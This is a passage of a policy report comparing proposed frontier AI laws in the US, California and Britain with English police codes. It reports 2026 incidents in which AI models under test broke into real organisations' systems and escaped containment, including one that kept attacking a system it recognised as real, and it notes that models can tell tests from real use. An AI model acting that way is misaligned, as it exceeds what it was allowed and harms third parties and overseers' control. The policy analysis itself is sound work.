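The AI incidents of 2026 have identifiable victims, but those victims are unlikely to move a parliament to act. Hugging Face is a technology company, and Anthropic has not named the three organisations that its models broke into. None of them has lost anything comparable to the years that the Confait youths spent in custody, and an MP would probably not campaign for them as Christopher Price did for the youths. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions affects many more voters, but it seems to have been an ordinary crime with better tools,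 so it strengthens the case for cyber defences more than the case for regulating how companies test models.

Nobody with legal authority has yet found the companies at fault, but both have admitted failures. OpenAI wrote that its incident "should never have occurred", and both companies listed precautions they had failed to take. These admissions settle many of the facts, a step that took eight years in the Confait case. But each company still decides for itself what kind of failure it was. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that it blamed the test environment more than the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for the misconfigured environment, but it fits less well with the model that recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking them.

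Outsiders have investigated, though not on a government's behalf. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published their own report on the alignment problems behind OpenAI's incident the same day OpenAI published its account. Anthropic planned a similar review by METR, with access to all the transcripts. Neither METR nor Redwood can compel a company to give evidence. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has the expertise to lead an official inquiry, but it would have to investigate its own tests too.

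Research on ordinary practice has barely begun. Anthropic's review found a break-in in about one run in 23,500, while the institute found unsanctioned action in about one run in 12. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only successful intrusions across a wide range of tests, and the institute also counted failed attempts, in just two exercises. Neither figure shows how often such behaviour occurs across the industry, or with the models that customers use. Measuring this would be far easier than studying police interviews was in the 1970s, because AI companies can keep full transcripts, but researchers would need the companies' permission or a law giving them access.

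The remaining condition is a bargain that both sides could accept. The United States has a plausible one on paper, and Britain does not.

### The FRONTIER Act and the override of state laws

AI developers working across the United States would like one national set of rules, and only Congress can reliably give them that. In 2025 the House narrowly approved a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, as New Statesman (2025) reported. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The ten-year ban, like England's 1972 proposal to weaken the right of silence, offered one side what it wanted and the other very little in return.

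Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers critics of the industry considerably more, and its duties increase with a company's size.

| Type of developer | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
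| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously |

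Companies would still write their own frameworks, but a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for them and review them every year. This would be the first time American law let a public official set such requirements.

The annual audit would check whether a company had kept its own promises, much as in Illinois. The licensed organisations would also judge whether the promises were good enough. They would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a strange question to put to a private inspector, because the answer depends on how many deaths a society will risk for a given benefit,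 which is a political choice.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations.

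Whether the July incidents would have to be reported depends on how the law defines an incident. Unlike California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' escape within 72 hours of learning enough about it. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so Anthropic could argue that it never lost control of its models because they were attempting the exercise it had set them.

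In return, developers would get what Obernolte's office calls "a single, clear national standard". States could not impose new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois Acts as the kind of law the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not exempt laws already in force. States would keep their general laws and their rules on child protection, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal Act.

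This exchange resembles the one behind PACE, because the regulated side wants something only the legislature can give it. It also carries the same danger for supporters of regulation. Congress could keep the override but weaken the safeguards as the bill went through, leaving the public with less protection than the states give it now.

The bill has made little progress. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven other or related AI bills had cleared committees by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress with different members.

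### Why Britain has held back

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2026 the government had not introduced such a bill, and the Business Secretary, Reynolds, was arguing against one. In response to calls for compulsory independent testing, he told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also thought the concentration of frontier AI in America and China limited what Britain could achieve alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

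Reynolds has a point about leverage, since a company could give up British customers more easily than American ones. But the same companies already accept binding duties in California and the EU. He would need to show that a British duty, such as a test that could delay a release, would drive them away when those duties have not. His argument also does not apply to every rule, since a company is unlikely to withdraw a profitable product because it has to report a break-in to the government.

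Britain also has little to offer developers in return for accepting a statutory code. The police needed Parliament to give them wider powers, but American developers can sell their models in Britain without a new Act. Copyright may be an exception. Narayan has claimed that developing a frontier language model in Britain is illegal under current copyright law. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese interviewed, said this overstated the position, but agreed that licensing the huge amounts of material developers need is difficult and expensive. A government could offer to relax those rules in exchange for safety duties, though writers and artists would lose some protection as a result.

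Burnham prefers an international route. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to develop a global code. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global limits, but warns that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. If ministers wait for both, either country can delay a British law indefinitely.

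New pledges make waiting easier to defend. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. They grew out of a September summit that King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026). The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft as signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that companies helped develop the text, and reports that the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

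These principles are much vaguer than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, when each agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. They are unlikely to change how anyone seals off a test environment. Their political effect could be larger, because a royal summit with the heads of the leading AI companies could give ministers a reason not to legislate, as the *Turnbull* judgment did on identification evidence.

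### Before or after a disaster

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and warned that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have similar abilities. If so, governments have limited time to learn from incidents that hurt nobody. The Confait judgment took more than ten years to produce statutory codes. The FRONTIER Act would be much quicker, but its deadlines still allow 180 days for the first rules and a year for the first frameworks and audits. The licensed organisations might not start work until well into the second year. A legislature that waits for a disaster before acting will therefore leave people exposed for some time afterwards, and it cannot reverse mass deaths the way a court can quash a conviction.

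The case for waiting is that, until recently, no one knew much about what the right rules were. A lawmaker in 2025 who wanted to make AI safer might well have required more testing for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 such tests themselves proved dangerous, even at a government institute. California's legislators had a year's head start on most others, but their definition of an incident probably excludes the best-known ones so far. The FRONTIER Act may have a similar flaw. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so if companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models within the Act.

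Still, voluntary rules can entrench bad practice as firmly as statutory codes can. The 1912 test for cautioning suspects, which depended on the officer's own intentions, lasted 52 years without statutory backing. But under PACE, the Home Office rewrote the code on legal advice within about five years, after researchers showed how officers were getting round it. Whether a bad rule survives seems to depend less on its legal force than on whether someone has the evidence and the power to change it.

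That favours legislating early for rules that will be useful whatever the best technical practice turns out to be, and leaving detailed standards until people understand them better. Incident reporting is the clearest example. Anthropic's models first broke into a real system in April, and the company found out in July only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to check.

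## How could a statutory code for frontier AI be drafted?

Incident reporting rules need little technical detail, but most other rules for frontier AI need a lot. Two reports on California's law, both published in November 2026, differed on who should decide that detail. In one, a state agency recommended that the state set minimum standards. The other, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, favoured letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks them.

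### California's two models

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state's report, citing the recent hacking incidents. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency about two months to advise on possible changes to the law. He asked about placing independent verification organisations inside the largest developers, having outsiders verify each company's framework, requiring a "kill switch", and making companies report more cases in which they lose control of a model. If outsiders verified the frameworks, a verification organisation would decide whether the standards for checking them were adequate.

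The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposed a larger role for the state. According to the governor's office's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents, disclose more about how far they had automated their research, and have verified plans for containing a model. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

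The agency also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI described this recommendation as a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But a power to set a cap could lead to anything from a ban to a limit no company ever reaches, depending on who uses it.

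None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to act quickly on it. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the recommendations or treat them as a minimum, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audits.

The baseline standards would be new for California. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that no current rule sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and that audits under a law Newsom signed in September are voluntary. Checking models during training would also cover those that developers don't plan to release. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a check just before release would have missed it.

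The Carnegie report starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, would leave the design of safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, but require them to disclose their evidence and let public bodies test their claims. They defend SB 53 as a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later laws. They also want better evaluation of models, fuller incident reporting and a response to self-improving AI.

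*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Newsom's request, first outlined this "trust but verify" approach. It also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", a line quoted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Yet SB 53 as passed relies much more on trust than on verification. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis from September 2025, the bill's backers, to satisfy opponents, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 is therefore a poor test of the Carnegie approach, because if it fails, the reason may be either that companies designed bad practices or that nobody checked them.

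Both reports favour verification, so their main disagreement is over who decides what is safe enough. A verifier who can only check whether a company followed its own framework has to pass a company that promised little. State standards would solve that problem, but only if officials knew enough to write good ones. They probably know enough about some subjects, such as sealing off test computers, but not about others, such as proving that a model has no hidden goals. The choice between the two approaches can therefore differ from rule to rule.

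### What belongs in the Act and what in the code

Lawmakers could decide in the Act how much risk the public should bear and leave choices that depend on current technical knowledge to the code, following the Royal Commission's division between Parliament and ministers. The Act would define which companies it covers and require them to assess and limit severe risks, keep records and report incidents. The code would specify which abilities to test for, how to isolate a test and how to protect a model's weights.

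SB 53 shows the risk of writing details into the statute itself. Its definition of a reportable incident probably leaves out the best-known incidents of 2026, and only the legislature can change it. Moses explains that a new California law ordinarily takes effect the following January, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent. An earlier version of the bill allowed the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but that power was also dropped during negotiations.

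A bill introduced on 7 December goes to the other extreme. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to AI self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Quarterly review is fast enough for the subject, but the bill lets an emergency-planning office decide how quickly a major industry may advance. The legislature could keep more control by setting upper and lower bounds in the Act and letting the office choose figures between them.

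### Who drafts the code and who approves it

Companies have to be involved in the drafting because they understand their models best. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new regulation. He says regulators will need technical input from AI companies, but he doesn't think the companies should write their own rules.

How they give that input makes a large difference. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working out safety measures with companies in secret, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". On 3 December, the chairs of its AI task force and company leaders agreed the first deadlines under their nonbinding accord, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). Private talks can move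 quickly and let companies discuss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but outsiders cannot point out a missing rule until the two sides have settled the text.

A legislature could instead have the code drafted by a body that neither the companies nor ministers control. The EU appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In California, a ballot measure proposed for 2026 would create an independent commission with authority to regulate frontier companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026).

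Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another author has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. These moves suggest that many people qualified to draft a code will have worked for a company it covers, or may soon do so, though they don't show that the report was biased. Drafters should at least declare their interests and publish companies' comments. They should publish later drafts as well as the first, because the Home Office was criticised for relying mainly on the police after the first consultation when it revised Code C in 1991.

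The simplest way to approve a code is for the legislature to vote on the whole text. California considered a narrower check in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. One version of the bill would have required a board to approve regulations before they took effect, according to the California Legislature's summary. A board can understand technical changes better than most legislators, but voters cannot remove its members.

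The procedure could also depend on whether a change strengthens or weakens the code, a distinction PACE does not make. An AI regulator could add a safeguard quickly but would need the legislature's approval to remove one. Emergencies need an even faster procedure, so the regulator could issue a temporary rule at once, which would lapse after a few months unless legislators confirmed it. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own testing failure within a week of OpenAI's announcement in July, and an ordinary consultation could not have produced a new rule in that time.

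### Exact rules or general standards

An exact rule states what a company must do, such as report an incident within 72 hours, while a general standard states the result it must achieve, such as "adequate" safeguards. Exact rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date faster and are easier to satisfy without improving safety. A general standard can still apply after the technology changes, but a company may not know what the standard requires until a regulator or court judges whether the company met it.

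The Royal Commission preferred rules whose breach can be demonstrated. A rule on isolating tests easily meets that preference, because whether the computers could reach the internet is a matter of fact. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models had internet access although the company thought they did not, and an inspector could have checked the connection without determining the models' motives. Lorica also sees training security as an area where concrete requirements make sense.

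A cap on self-improvement is much harder to apply. Officials can measure computing power, but they also have to decide which uses of it count. Lorica asks whether it would count if a coding agent improved a training system, or ran experiments and picked the best result. If the answer is unclear, a company could stay under the cap by relabelling its work. The same problem would affect the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI in a package of bills that KTVU reported in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

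A waiting period before internal use is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to check two dates. But Lorica doubts the value of proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company uses a model for its own research. Customers may never discover what a model would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems. The waiting period could therefore delay useful work without revealing the main danger.

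Some general standards are unavoidable because no one can reduce a judgment like "acceptable risk" to a checklist. But the drafters can make part of the decision checkable by requiring a named executive to record the evidence and reasons before a release, much as a police superintendent must record the reasons for delaying a suspect's access to a solicitor. A regulator can then easily prove that the executive recorded no reasons beforehand, even though it may struggle to prove that the executive's judgment was wrong.

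### Redrafting one of Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities every three months. The clause was precise enough for Anthropic to find that it had finished one round three days late. A legislature could turn the clause into law at three levels, following the layers of PACE.

| Level | Possible wording | Who could change it |
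|---|---|---|
| Duty in the Act | A large developer must test its frontier models for dangerous abilities at the intervals set by the code, from training until it stops using them, and keep a full record. | The legislature |
| Rule in the code | A developer must finish each round of tests within three months of the last. If it expects to be late, it must tell the regulator why before the deadline, and it may not give anyone new access to the model until the round is complete. | The regulator, with the legislature's approval for any loosening |
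| Note for guidance | Testers should normally use the best available techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. | The regulator |

The redraft would bind every large developer, including those that never made such a promise. The dates in the record would prove a breach, and the regulator would learn that a round would be late before the deadline passed. Anthropic responded to its lapses partly by extending the interval to six months. Under the redraft, it would first have had to persuade someone else that the longer interval was safe.

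But Anthropic's reason for the change, that rushed tests were worse, is plausible. If it was right, the code would force companies to keep running poor tests until the regulator and the legislature agreed to a longer interval. A company could also meet every deadline with a weak test. Anthropic found that it had left out some basic techniques for drawing out its models' abilities, which probably mattered more than the three days. The redraft mentions those techniques only in the note, because the best ones keep changing, so leaving them out would be harder to punish than missing a deadline.

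A bigger change in methods would cause problems in both the code and the Act. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and companies may come to rely more on continuous monitoring or on examining a model's internal workings. Neither is carried out in "rounds". The code would then require companies to continue obsolete tests alongside the better method, and even the duty in the Act would be out of date, because it is based on testing at intervals. Higher-level rules should therefore say less about method. A duty to "assess the risk of" something would last longer than a duty to "test for" it.

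One remedy would be to let a developer use a different method if the regulator agrees in writing that it gives at least as much protection. The regulator could grant permission for a fixed trial period, just as the Home Secretary can try out limited changes to a police code. This would keep the rule exact for companies that follow it and leave room for better methods. But it would work only if the regulator had staff who could judge a new method, and a weak regulator might approve whatever the largest companies asked for.

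### Which companies and which uses

Lawmakers have differed widely on which companies to cover. Coverage under SB 53 depends on computing power and revenue. Becker said his bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them. The state's November recommendations would apply baseline standards to every AI company.

A code that applies only to a few large companies keeps costs down and lets a small regulator learn the subject. But the California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. A code that applies to every company would cover those models, but requiring independent testing at every stage could ruin a start-up that only adapts someone else's model.

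Defining some duties by activity would avoid much of this difficulty. The code could require anyone who tests a capable model's hacking skills to isolate the test, whatever their size. This would also cover organisations that a code for developers would miss because they do not build frontier models, such as Irregular, which supplied the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, and the government institute that ran the British tests. OpenAI has proposed similarly broad duties for computer security. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it calls on governments to require developers, services that host models, organisations that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control.

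The heavier duties could still apply only to the largest developers, but they should cover internal use of models. A company can give a model access to its source code, computing power and research months before any customer uses it. If the statutory code applied only on release, a company could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model for its own research.

### When a code copies the largest companies

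Drafters who need workable rules quickly will probably look at what leading companies already do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU's code, but also on SB 53 and METR's survey of what existing company policies have in common. Such texts save smaller companies a lot of work, but they can also turn a common practice into a standard even if no one has shown that it makes AI models safer.

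Rules copied from existing practice are known to be feasible, and the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code benefited from years of voluntary use. But copying AI companies' current practice would set a low standard. Even a company that combined the best practice from all twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded would have earned only about half marks. A code could also copy methods that only large companies can afford, such as big internal safety teams, and so protect those companies from competitors with cheaper ways of achieving the same result.

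ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes standards that would reflect the best practice supported by leading safety research and could never fall below a level already set. The government would check both whether each company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. The ban on lowering standards would stop companies from gradually negotiating them down, but it could also lock in a mistake. For example, extending the interval between tests from three months to six would look like a lower standard even if the tests became much better. The ban should therefore apply to the overall level of protection instead of to each numerical requirement, although that would make a breach harder to show.

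A sunset clause, under which the code expires on a set date unless renewed, would force lawmakers to reconsider copied rules. It would also give companies that dislike the code a reason to delay its replacement, because they could fall back on their own frameworks if it lapsed. A safer version would make individual technical rules expire while the duties in the Act continued.

Scheduled reviews avoid that problem, but they need evidence like the research behind the 1991 changes to Code C. Independent researchers would find it harder to do such work on AI in California because, according to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep some of this material from attackers and competitors, but a code could still give approved researchers confidential access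 and require the regulator to publish how often each rule had revealed a problem.

OpenAI argues that policy should develop "openly and repeatedly". Open consultation would let smaller companies and independent researchers challenge a rule that just describes how the market leaders work. But the largest companies have the resources to answer every consultation in detail, so a regulator that goes by the number of responses will hear mostly from them. It would do better to ask for evidence that a proposed rule reduces risk, and to publish its reasons when it adopts a company's wording.

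## What could enforce a code for frontier AI?

A code for frontier AI will do little good if a regulator learns of breaches only after they have caused damage. The experience of English policing supports earlier checks, because courts examine so few cases. A regulator that waited for AI incidents might examine even fewer cases, since almost none of Anthropic's test runs involved a break-in.

### Five police controls and their AI counterparts

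| Police control | Nearest AI counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Custody officer | A safety officer inside the company who can refuse a test, a release or an internal use | Weak, unless the law protects the officer |
| Custody record | Compulsory logs of tests and of models' internal use | Close, and in some ways better |
| Solicitor | An outside evaluator | Partial, because the people at risk are not the evaluator's clients |
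| Inspection | A regulator's access to staff, records and models | Close for security, weaker for judging a model |
| Exclusion of evidence | Loss of permission to release, sell or use a model | Similar in purpose, but with much wider effects |

Custody officers and internal safety officers both work for the organisation they are supposed to restrain. PACE deals with this by keeping the custody officer out of the investigation, but at Anthropic the chief executive shares most of the main safety decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Custody officers almost never refuse to detain anyone, although a refusal does their force little harm. Holding back a new model could cost the company many millions of dollars, so a safety officer might refuse even less often.

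A code could protect the officer from dismissal and ban bonuses tied to sales. It could also require any executive who overrules a refusal to send the regulator written reasons immediately. That duty would probably help most, because the regulator could then act on a disagreement that would otherwise stay within the company.

Logs are the best match. A sergeant has to write down that a suspect asked for a solicitor, and may forget or lie, while software can record each of a model's actions as it happens. But the company controls the software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, lists as one threat an operator that lies about which model it is running. A useful log would therefore identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards in place, and an outside body would keep a copy. Somebody also has to read the logs, as Anthropic's late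 discovery of its own break-ins showed.

A solicitor acts for the suspect, whom a breach would hurt, and can advise the suspect to stop answering. Outside evaluators have no such client and usually have no power to stop a company's work. They also attend by invitation, and the company may redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. A code could give evaluators access during training and testing, and let them report to the regulator without the company's consent. Their presence alone would not be enough. In the Cardiff case, Stephen Miller's solicitor sat through the shouting without objecting.

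Inspectors can visit police stations unannounced and look in the cells. An inspector at an AI company could check just as easily whether a test environment is sealed, but could not determine during a visit whether a model has hidden goals. To find that out, a regulator would need its own researchers, the computing power to rerun tests and probably weeks of access.

### Ten gaps in Britain's powers

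Britain has the expertise for several of these controls but lacks the legal powers. In October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Commons committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In an earlier letter to the committee's chair, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

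The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The committee's eleven members, from three parties, pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Nothing guarantees that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, and no one has to act if its assessment of a model differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps, most of which other governments have at least partly filled.

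| Gap in Britain | Closest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | The EU's code names the main risks, but each company sets its own acceptable level |
| Statutory access to models | The European Commission can demand information and examine a model |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Illinois will require a yearly audit |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | California requires summaries of the risks from internal use |
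| Evidence of safety before release | California requires a published summary of risk assessments, which no official has to approve |
| Compulsory incident reporting | California, New York and Illinois require reports within set times |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | The European Commission can restrict or recall one |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | The EU has a general duty to reduce systemic risk |
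| Liability and redress | A new California law lets courts consider audits in civil claims |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California lets some employees sue over retaliation |

The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps. To close them, public bodies would need statutory access to models and the power to restrict or halt them, and independent verification and incident reports would have to be mandatory. The committee believes that a government answerable to Parliament must decide how much risk society should accept. The committee also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm, which could cover dangers that a detailed code had missed.

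These powers depend on one another. A regulator can hardly justify halting a model it has never examined, and it may not know which model to examine unless companies have to report incidents. The regulator should therefore get access to models early, even if ministers are not ready to take a power to stop releases.

Britain would struggle to use some of these powers abroad. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Training and internal use would therefore be the hardest activities for it to regulate alone, except at companies with laboratories in Britain, such as Google DeepMind.

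### California's auditors

California is creating a profession of AI auditors before it requires any company to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating them by January 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending them that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation will report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

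AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813, which he wrote, a "voluntary flexible framework", and the California State Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none. A state Senate committee's analysis of an early draft of AB 1405 presented the register as preparation in case a later law required audits. That order makes some sense, because requiring audits before there are auditors to do them would produce bad audits. But Illinois is due to require audits a year before California has to open its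 register. Newsom has since told agencies to speed up work on both California laws.

According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua also reported that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

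SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a company from openly paying for a favourable result. But very few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that loses one customer may lose much of its income. Auditors may therefore feel pressure to give favourable results even when their pay does not depend on them.

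Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred them from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job at the company only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans relationships likely to impair their independence, but an auditor could probably still ask about a job within days of signing a favourable report.

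The duty solicitor scheme at police stations avoids part of this problem. The public pays the solicitor, and a rota decides who is on call, so the police neither choose nor pay the person who checks them. An AI regulator could charge companies a levy, assign the auditors itself and rotate them every few years. New York and Illinois already make large developers contribute to the regulator's costs. Companies would reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to an auditor they had not chosen, so the auditors would need to be bound by strict confidentiality.

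### Power to stop a model

When a judge excludes a confession, the police lose what they gained by breaking the rules. A regulator could similarly withdraw an AI company's permission to sell a model that the company had not tested properly. But developers generally don't need permission to release a model at present, so a legislature would have to create either a licence or a power to order a company to stop selling a model.

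Under a licence, the company has to show that its model is safe enough, and any delay hurts the company. A stop order requires the regulator to show that the model is dangerous, and the public bears the risk while the regulator gathers evidence. PACE combines the two approaches by letting police detain a suspect first but requiring higher authority to continue the detention. A code could similarly let a company release a model to a limited number of customers but require the company to justify each wider release.

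California's November recommendations would pair an emergency shutdown power with verified shutdown plans from the companies, according to the Governor of California. Verification matters because a company may not know how to stop every copy of a model quickly. A sudden shutdown could also harm customers that rely on the model, such as hospitals, so a good plan would switch them to an older, safer model.

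Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 control mechanisms he studied rest on technology already in commercial use, but that they are ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled attackers. These ratings are largely one researcher's, although a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards, though controls outside the model, such as those of a cloud computing provider, may survive. Once a company has published the weights, an order to shut the model down cannot reach every copy.

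The power has to cover training and internal use as well as sales, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that broke into Hugging Face. It also has to come with a duty to report dangers promptly, since officials can't order a shutdown over a danger they don't know about.

Regulators may hesitate to use such a drastic power, just as the Royal Commission did not want whole prosecutions to fail over minor lapses. Smaller steps would be easier to justify. The regulator could suspend one of the model's abilities, stop the company from taking new customers for the model, or require closer monitoring until the company fixed the fault.

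### The arithmetic of deterrence

Fines also need to be large enough to matter. The table applies three maximum penalties to a company with annual revenue of $50 billion: California's $1 million per violation, New York and Illinois's $3 million for repeat violations, and the EU's 3% of revenue.

| Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it in revenue | Chance of a penalty needed to cancel out a $20 million gain |
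|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour | Even certainty is not enough |
| 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days | About 1.3% |

The last column assumes that the company could make $20 million in extra profit by skipping a round of tests and releasing a model early. If it cared only about money, it would break the rule whenever that gain was larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $1.5 billion fine would therefore deter the company if the regulator caught and fined more than one such breach in 75. With a $1 million fine, the company would still gain $19 million per breach even if the regulator caught every one.

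Better inspection therefore cannot make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain. But the total penalty could be larger than this calculation assumes, because a court might count several violations and the company could lose customers, staff or public trust. It could also be smaller, because the EU's figure is a maximum and the Commission would probably fine most companies much less.

Losing permission to sell a model can cost a company as much as the largest fine. Suppose the model brings in a fifth of the company's revenue, or about $27 million a day. A 45-day suspension, the limit for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would put about $1.2 billion of sales at risk, though some customers would switch to the company's other models. The bill's penalty for breaking such an order is $10 million a day, which is less than the model's daily revenue, so a company with low running costs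 might find it cheaper to keep selling and pay the penalty.

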